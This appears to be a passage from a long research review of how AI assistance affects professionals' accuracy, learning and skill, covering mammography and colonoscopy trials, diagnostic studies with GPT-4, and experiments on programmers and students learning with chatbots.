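In a mammography screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and did 44% less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including cancers diagnosed between screenings, which could be ones the radiologists had missed. The number of these was no higher with AI, and the small decrease could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

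A small eye-tracking experiment described by Sánchez suggests that radiologists may not resist wrong advice from AI, and MASAI does not show that they do. Ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. People seem to take a missing mark as reassurance, so it can mislead them much as a wrong mark does.

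An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose that the AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers, and that radiologists working without it find 71% of cancers, whether or not the AI would mark them. If their detection rate on the 10 unmarked cancers falls to 39% when they use the AI, they miss about three more. But if the AI also raises their detection rate on the 90 marked cancers by four percentage points, they find more cancers overall, even though they have become worse at catching the AI's errors.

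### When a human check improves on the AI

MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added. Other studies have compared people using AI with AI alone, and in several of them the people added little or made the results worse.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, scored 92% on its own, well above the doctors who could use it.

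The trial did not establish why. The doctors may have written poor prompts, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. The conditions also favoured the model. Someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic. The scoring rewarded listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can do at length in seconds.

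The eardrum and Barrett's studies give enough information to work out what the people contributed. In the eardrum study, the researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves. In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists' figures come from their 1,034 recorded decisions.

| | Barrett's oesophagus | Eardrums |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 69% correct | 64% correct |
| People with AI | 74% correct | 75% correct |
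| AI alone | 85% correct | 86% correct |
| Wrong AI outputs that people got right | 36% | 25% |
| Correct AI outputs that people got wrong | 19% | 17% |

The endoscopists were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. They reached the right answer in 55 of the 154 cases where the AI was wrong, but a wrong one in 165 of the 880 where it was right, so they introduced three errors for every one they corrected. Roser and colleagues point out that "blind trust" in the AI would have corrected the 16% of cases in which endoscopists disregarded correct advice. That figure overstates the gain, because blind trust would also have lost the 55 cases where the endoscopists corrected the AI, leaving a net improvement of about 11 percentage points.

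Counting cases gives every mistake equal weight. The human check could still have been worthwhile if the endoscopists' corrections mostly caught cancers the AI had missed, and the errors they introduced mostly led to biopsies of healthy tissue. The published counts don't separate missed cancers from unnecessary biopsies. The case for keeping a human check is clearer in intensive care. The doctors there rejected 29% of the safe recommendations, but a doctor who rejects a safe dose uses their own instead, which may be just as good, whereas a dangerous dose could kill the patient.

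People improve on an AI's answers more when the AI is weak. The AI in the radiography study was right 57% of the time. After seeing its diagnosis, qualified radiographers were right 65% of the time and students 54%, but the samples are too small to be sure that the radiographers did better than the AI or that the students did worse.

The kind of output may matter as much as its quality. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis would explain why doctors gained from AI in screening but not in the GPT-4 trial. No study has tested it by varying how hard the output is to check while holding the rest constant.

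A check is also less useful when the checker stops forming an independent view. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms before and after seeing an AI's assessment. When they kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI rather than something they had noticed on a second look. A hospital might count such a case as two agreeing opinions even though the second had added little.

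Newer trials of language models have not settled the matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had AI training or when the system is built for collaboration. The introduction to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 trial with 97 participants, still calls the evidence "limited and mixed". In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the benefit shrank markedly when the suggestions were biased. Less experienced people may therefore gain the most from good AI advice while being the least able to recognize bad advice.

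### Why years of experience are a poor measure of tacit knowledge

These results don't test the argument that supervisors need tacit knowledge, because the researchers sorted people by years of experience, job title or stage of training, and none of these measures tacit knowledge. The mammogram and resident studies therefore shouldn't be counted as support for the argument, nor the Barrett's study as evidence against it.

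The labels cover very different gaps in experience. In the Barrett's study, the experts averaged 15 years of practice and assessed 71 such patients a year, while the non-experts averaged 10 years and assessed 60. Comparing such similar groups could hardly reveal much about the effect of experience. The advanced residents had at most five years of training, yet wrong advice affected them far less than it affected radiologists with 15 years of experience. This is probably partly because the residents' task was easier, but they had also recently completed a placement in the kind of case they were judging.

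People also learn little from years of practice without feedback. Without AI, medical students diagnosed 64% of the eardrums correctly, doctors with up to five years' experience 61%, and doctors with 11 years or more 69%. A family doctor who mistakes fluid in a child's ear for an infection may never find out, because the child often recovers either way. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people can trust their intuition only if they have had the chance to learn from results.

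When experienced people do better, they may be using knowledge they could put into words. The residents in the breast-scan study read written descriptions of each scan, so someone else had already examined the images. The residents only had to know which descriptions suggest cancer and what to do about them, and much of that is in textbooks and the BI-RADS manual. So although this study found the largest effect of training, it may be the least informative about tacit knowledge.

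In the Barrett's study, endoscopists seemed to rely on something closer to tacit knowledge, and it did not help them. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, they often could say only that it "did not feel right". Such a feeling may be a sign of expertise, as an earlier section noted, but here the endoscopists were rejecting advice that was usually correct. The experts were also more confident than the others whether or not they were right, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the feeling deserves attention.

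For an employer choosing supervisors, a candidate's performance on the task without AI is likely to be a better guide than length of service. In the eardrum study, the group that did best without AI also did best when the AI was wrong. The programming experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion.

None of these experiments tests whether that skill has to come from doing the work, because their participants had all learnt, or were learning, by treating patients or reading scans. To find out, researchers would need to compare such people with people who have only learnt to judge finished work, as proposed earlier. Both groups would have to perform equally well without AI.

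## Experiments on learning while using AI

If supervisors need to be good at the task without AI, it matters whether junior staff can become good at it while AI does much of the work. Researchers have studied this by having some people learn with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without AI. The AI users learnt less in some experiments and more in others. The result seems to depend largely on whether people used the AI to understand the task or to avoid doing it.

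### Performance during practice and lasting learning

People can do well in practice without learning much. Psychologists use "performance" for what someone achieves during practice and "learning" for the lasting change in what they can do. To measure learning, researchers have to test people without the help they had in practice, preferably after a delay and on different problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) expresses learning as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are a person's unaided capability before and after a period of using AI. It treats the work they produce with AI as a separate quantity, Y. Employers mostly see Y, which can rise while ΔK is zero or negative.

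A trial at a large Turkish high school shows how far the two can diverge. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some a version that offered hints without revealing the answer, and the rest no AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to pupils without AI:

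| | Practice problems solved | Score on a later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Practice results alone would have misled a teacher, because they improved with both chatbots. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints in the other chatbot seem to have prevented most of the harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learnt.

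### Developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people who work with AI learn to check its work. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half of the programmers a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone had the instructions and could search the web.

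The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that kept counting the seconds while other parts of the program ran and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee of $150. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin chose these subjects with supervision in mind and left out writing code, partly because forgotten syntax is quick to look up.

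The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points is about 15% of the quiz's total points. The averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked without AI would have the higher score about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

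The AI users were not significantly faster either, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but some people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment, which may be why the difference in speed shrank.

AI users lagged most on the debugging questions and least on reading code, probably because they had less practice fixing errors. The median AI user ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for those without AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, which teach little. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a function without telling the program to wait for it. People had to work out what had gone wrong before they could continue, and the quiz tested some of the same ideas. Debugging is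 probably the skill that a supervisor of coding agents needs most, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the result needs repeating.

Only four of the 52 participants had three years or less of programming experience, and 29 had at least seven. The participants were learning one library, whereas a junior developer may also be learning how to program. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show how AI affects beginners. AI might reduce beginners' learning more than experienced programmers', because beginners have less general knowledge to fill the gaps, or it might reduce it less, if they would have been stuck without AI.

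### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
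| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Each pattern describes between two and seven people, who chose it themselves, so this is weak evidence about which habits are good or bad. The 86% comes from two people, who may already have been good at this kind of programming. Even a partial understanding of a subject can help people ask sharper questions about it, and someone who is lost may have little choice but to paste in error messages. That could explain why the people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring.

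The patterns suggest that people can ask the AI for code and still learn. The two top scorers started much like the people who delegated everything, and differed mainly in asking about the code afterwards. Spending more time doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since some participants retyped the AI's code by hand and took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. He calculates that the AI users were about 25% faster, excluding those who spent their time retyping. A developer who learns 75% as much per task would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more tasks. Goedecke isn't sure that this happens in practice. His calculation also assumes that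 doing more tasks makes up for the missing 25%. If AI users aren't learning how to diagnose errors, they may not learn it however many tasks they complete.

### Persistence after the AI is gone

People who have practised with AI may also give up sooner without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which adults solved short problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI every solution, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

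| Experiment | Solved: had used AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who could not do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. For the improved version, the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available. The gap between the groups in the share of problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically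 significant.

In that version, participants also reported how they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Since neither of these groups practised with AI, the people who ignored it were presumably more able or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated, so the AI did not necessarily cause their low scores. The three problems at the start showed no significant difference between these groups, but a small one would hardly have shown up on so few easy problems.

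It is also unclear how much of this is about learning. Most adults were taught fractions at school, and the participants took the test within minutes of losing the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder than before. A supervisor who expects quick answers might stop checking too soon. But nobody retested the participants the next day, and the effect may have worn off by then.

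### Experiments where people learnt more with AI

Students at Middlebury College in the US learnt more when they could use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a short test, and a week later they took a longer test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

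On the immediate test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may have inflated the immediate result, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out students who admitted cheating reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. The later result is less precise, but it is also less suspect because nobody broke the rules on that test.

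Several differences might explain why these students gained and the programmers lost. The students had a fixed amount of time, which nearly all of them used, while the programmers were supposed to finish quickly. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. The students also knew that they would be tested, and correct answers earned them lottery tickets, whereas the programmers received the same fee whatever they learnt. The students' tests covered facts and concepts. A clear explanation of carbon capture may teach someone most of what such a test covers, but an explanation of a bug gives less practice at finding the next one. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

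How the students used AI seems to have mattered too, though again they chose how to use it. Those who used it mainly for explanations were still ahead on the test a week later, but not by a statistically significant margin. About six students had it do the work for them. Graders rated their original essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than anyone else's.

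Law students also did better after using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), participants, some of them using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a memo drawing together several legal sources on an unfamiliar subject. According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Centennial Man (2026), those who used AI wrote better memos in less time. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also did better when everyone had to apply the same legal principles without AI. At the end, all participants used AI to revise their work. This improved weak memos but made strong ones worse, which suggests that some participants could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

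The most relevant workplace experiment gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. According to the newsletter The Signal, it lasted three months and included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations above those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Yao (2026) explains in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that juniors who had used AI produced more good work and more poor work than juniors who had not. A firm that looked only at the average would have missed this difference. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

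This may mean that people need prior knowledge to learn from an AI's drafts. A senior lawyer can see why the AI's wording is better or worse than their own, while a junior may have nothing to compare it with. But this idea doesn't explain why students who knew almost nothing about carbon capture learnt more with AI, unless learning facts takes less prior knowledge than learning to draft a patent.

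### Why effort may matter

Learning researchers have a general explanation for results like these. People often remember more when practice is harder, if the difficulty makes them recall something, monitor their own work or correct a mistake. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these "desirable difficulties". Fan argues that an AI system that removes such difficulties also removes the opportunity to learn from them.

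*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied effort directly. The researchers asked 124 people to put six objects in order using logical clues. In the middle of the experiment, some participants could give up a few points to have the AI place one object correctly. The researchers recorded how often people asked for help and how long they worked on each puzzle before asking. People who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more. After accounting for this share and initial ability, the researchers found no clear link between the number of requests and improvement.

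By this account, a trainee who tries a problem for ten minutes before asking for help may learn more than one who asks immediately, even if both get the same answer. But the people who persisted might have improved faster anyway. The evidence was weaker when Wu and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups. People with cheap access to AI improved somewhat less than people with none, mostly because they were slower afterwards, not because they made more mistakes.

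The puzzle results also show why an employer should not judge skill from work done with AI. Wu and colleagues used each person's speed and accuracy in the middle stage to predict how well they would do alone at the end. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and slightly too low for those who had not.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish trial. The others used methods such as written guidance, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores.

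More effort does not always produce more learning. The programmers in the pilot who were stuck on Python syntax put their effort into something they were not there to learn, and retyping code took effort but didn't help. Learners can also have too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which feedback on what to change led to far more revision than questions that only prompted them to reflect. Novices often did not know what to do with the questions. A junior who has no idea why a program fails may learn more from a good explanation than from another hour of working on it alone.

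### How typical the results are

The loss Shen and Tamkin found is larger than most studies of programming would suggest. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program with and without AI, with 1,069 participants in total. The average effect of AI on exam results was slightly positive, at 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47.

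That average mixes two kinds of exam. The effect was −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24) when students could not use AI in the exam, and 0.76 when the AI group could keep using it. An exam with AI measures what students can do with help, so only the −0.06 is evidence about unaided skill. It suggests that students neither gain nor lose much unaided skill on average, although a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

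The studies differed a great deal, and the average does not describe any one of them well. All the participants were at school or university, six of the ten studies did not randomly assign them, and the search ended before Shen and Tamkin published their experiment. Across 14 experiments in a wider range of subjects, including maths, medicine and programming, Contractor and Reyes found a more favourable average effect of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. Some of those experiments used AI built for teaching, which junior staff may not have at work.

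Records from online platforms cover much longer periods than experiments, but they are harder to interpret. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from a pattern of more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections.

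Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The association was not significant among users who had also reached the finals of elite competitions that ban AI. Among finalists who had started competing recently, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores in one of these competitions, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that people who let AI replace their practice fail to qualify for such competitions, while people who use it to support their practice get through.

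That fits the experiments, but other explanations are possible. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, whether or not they use AI. The change in practice did not clearly coincide with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool for programmers. The study's most useful point for employers is that two people with the same record of practice can have very different skills, which only a test without AI would reveal.

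*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of answers from an online maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students began to spend less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This pattern is hard to explain unless many students used AI both to practise and to cheat.

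### What researchers have not tested

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while people take months or years to learn a profession. Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week. Fan mentions an experiment with 120 students in which those who studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Even the three-month trial with patent lawyers covers only a small part of a junior's training. Over hundreds of tasks, a small loss might add up, or juniors might notice the gaps in their knowledge and fill them. Studies that compare skill before and after the arrival of AI cover longer periods, but they mostly concern qualified staff, who may lose a skill they already have.

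The AI systems also differed from the agents many developers now use. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to type questions to a chatbot and put the code into their own program. Some spent several minutes on a single question, and may have learnt something from working out what to ask. An agent can complete the whole task after one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way, which is plausible but untested. But someone who supervises agents all day gets a lot of practice reading code and deciding whether to accept it. If they find out which of their decisions were wrong, they might learn to judge code without having written much of it.

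None of these experiments measured how well people supervise AI afterwards. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, because people had to find faults in code, but the quiz did not measure how often people reject correct code. The patent lawyers' trial is also relevant because its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, includes tasks in which lawyers criticise existing drafts, with and without AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people completed a workplace task and then had to explain, without AI, the cause of the problem to an imaginary boss. Being able to explain work helps with checking it, but someone can summarise a wrong answer well.

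Participants also saw few wrong answers from the AI. Wu's simulated AI was always correct, Liu's had the solutions, and Shen and Tamkin's could produce working code for both tasks. These experiments can therefore show never-skilling, where people fail to learn because the AI does the work they would have practiced on, but they provide little evidence about mis-skilling, where people learn the AI's mistakes. People who encounter an AI's errors during training might absorb them or become better at spotting them.

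The comparison group matters too. Shen and Tamkin compared working with AI to working alone, whereas a junior at work can often ask a senior colleague. Someone who asks a colleague to fix every error might learn as little as someone who asks a chatbot. A good colleague might instead ask what the junior has tried, and use the answer to work out what the junior does not understand.

A better experiment would randomly assign juniors to work with or without AI for several months, then give them all real AI outputs with seeded errors and measure their catch rates and false alarm rates. The main obstacle is the sample size. With 26 people in each group, as in the Trio experiment, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, the size of the drop in problems solved in Liu's improved fractions experiment,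 they would need nearly 400 juniors in each group. Few employers train that many people for the same job at once, so several would have to run the experiment together.

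## Before-and-after studies of skill

Qualified staff already have the skills juniors are trying to learn, so the danger for qualified staff is losing them (deskilling). To detect this, researchers have to measure how well people work without AI, both before they start using it and again later. Most of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes. Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer, but researchers have less evidence of how well they flew before it arrived.

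### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

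The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After that, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.0089), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

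If the endoscopists were missing more growths, the additional ones they missed may have been mostly less serious. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, per examination before and 0.063 after, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in how often they missed a dangerous growth.

### What else changed in Poland

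Researchers making a before-and-after comparison can mistake any other change during the period for an effect of AI. For example, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Endoscopists found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole fall in detection. A three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result.

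The researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of the patients in the study.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a busier schedule could have left endoscopists tired or short of time. Their total workload may have risen less than that, because they had stopped doing screening examinations. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might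 have shown whether they were hurrying.

The season may also have affected detection, because the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Figures for the same months a year earlier would have helped show whether detection usually drops in winter.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The published counts give the following rates for each centre:

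| Centre | Before AI | Afterwards, without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, as one would expect if chance had raised some of those starting rates in the autumn. The same is true of the endoscopists, with the five women's rate falling from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Without Centre 3, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Deskilling could also make the highest rates fall most, since people who find more growths have more skill to lose.

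In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same AI device had increased detection by about a fifth. But endoscopists using it in the Polish centres found growths in only 25.3% of examinations, no more than they had found without it in the autumn. So detection may have fallen on days with the AI as well as on days without it. Different patients or rushed examinations would explain this, but deskilling would explain it only if endoscopists had also become less careful when the AI was on.

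A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during the same months would have dealt with many of these problems. If detection had fallen there as well, AI could hardly be the cause.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Someone who is used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively on a day without them.

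Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmless while the AI works, but risky when it fails or is unavailable. The study did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

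The distinction matters to employers because habits may be easier to restore than skills. If the endoscopists had only stopped searching actively, a reminder or a few days without AI might restore the habit, but if they had become worse at recognising adenomas, they would need to practise again.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their comparison in advance and included less experienced doctors. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

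The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth on the bowel lining that may or may not be an adenoma. The researchers expected AI to increase detection in both groups, and expected the improvement to last after they took the AI away.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
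| Experienced (6) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). The experienced group did not benefit significantly.

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. The less experienced group's average, which suggests it kept more than half of its gain, is misleading because the three members with the lowest starting rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which gave the others more weight. If each member had found polyps at the same rate as in the first phase, the average would still have been 35.8%. The researchers' analysis, which allows for differences between endoscopists, puts the odds of finding polyps at 1.03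 times the starting level (0.79 to 1.34).

Individual results varied in both directions. Among the experienced endoscopists, three did worse after AI than before and three did better. Among the less experienced, three did worse, two did about the same and two did better. One experienced endoscopist's rate fell from 36% to 28%, while another's rose from 14% to 28%, though the second figure comes from only 47 examinations. Differences like these are a poor way to judge who has lost skill.

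The less experienced doctors were also still learning. Their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a fall. The trial cannot rule this out because it had no group that practised without AI throughout. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, which would leave less progress for AI to slow.

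### How far the Norwegian trial weakens the Polish finding

The Norwegian results make it less likely that using AI for a period leaves experienced endoscopists with a large, lasting loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced group runs from about 23% to about 31%, which includes both a fall and a rise. A fall as large as the Polish one lies just outside that range, but a smaller loss remains possible.

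The two studies measured different things, however, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues try to reconcile the studies by suggesting that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), counts against this explanation. Half the examination rooms at the centre had AI, so, as in Poland, endoscopists worked with and without it during the same period. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations of each kind over three years, matching patients by their characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in examinations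 without it, while the others showed no significant change.

That study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), many more than the other two. But endoscopists may improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a small loss of skill caused by AI.

The Norwegian measure could also have missed a loss like the Polish one. It excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the number of advanced adenomas found in Poland barely changed, which suggests that endoscopists there may have been missing mainly small growths. Small growths are the least likely to be dangerous, though, so a loss confined to them would matter less to patients.

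Together, the three studies do not establish that using AI makes endoscopists less skilled. AI may have caused the decline in the Polish study, but patients, workload and chance could plausibly have contributed, and the two studies that followed people for longer found no decline. None of the three shows what happens to someone who uses AI for nearly every examination for ten years.

### Radiology residents who made fewer errors

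Some accounts contrast the Polish result with evidence that AI improves skill. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) mentions radiology residents whose error rate fell after they examined X-rays with AI. In the same article, Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, warns that the two studies are not really comparable.

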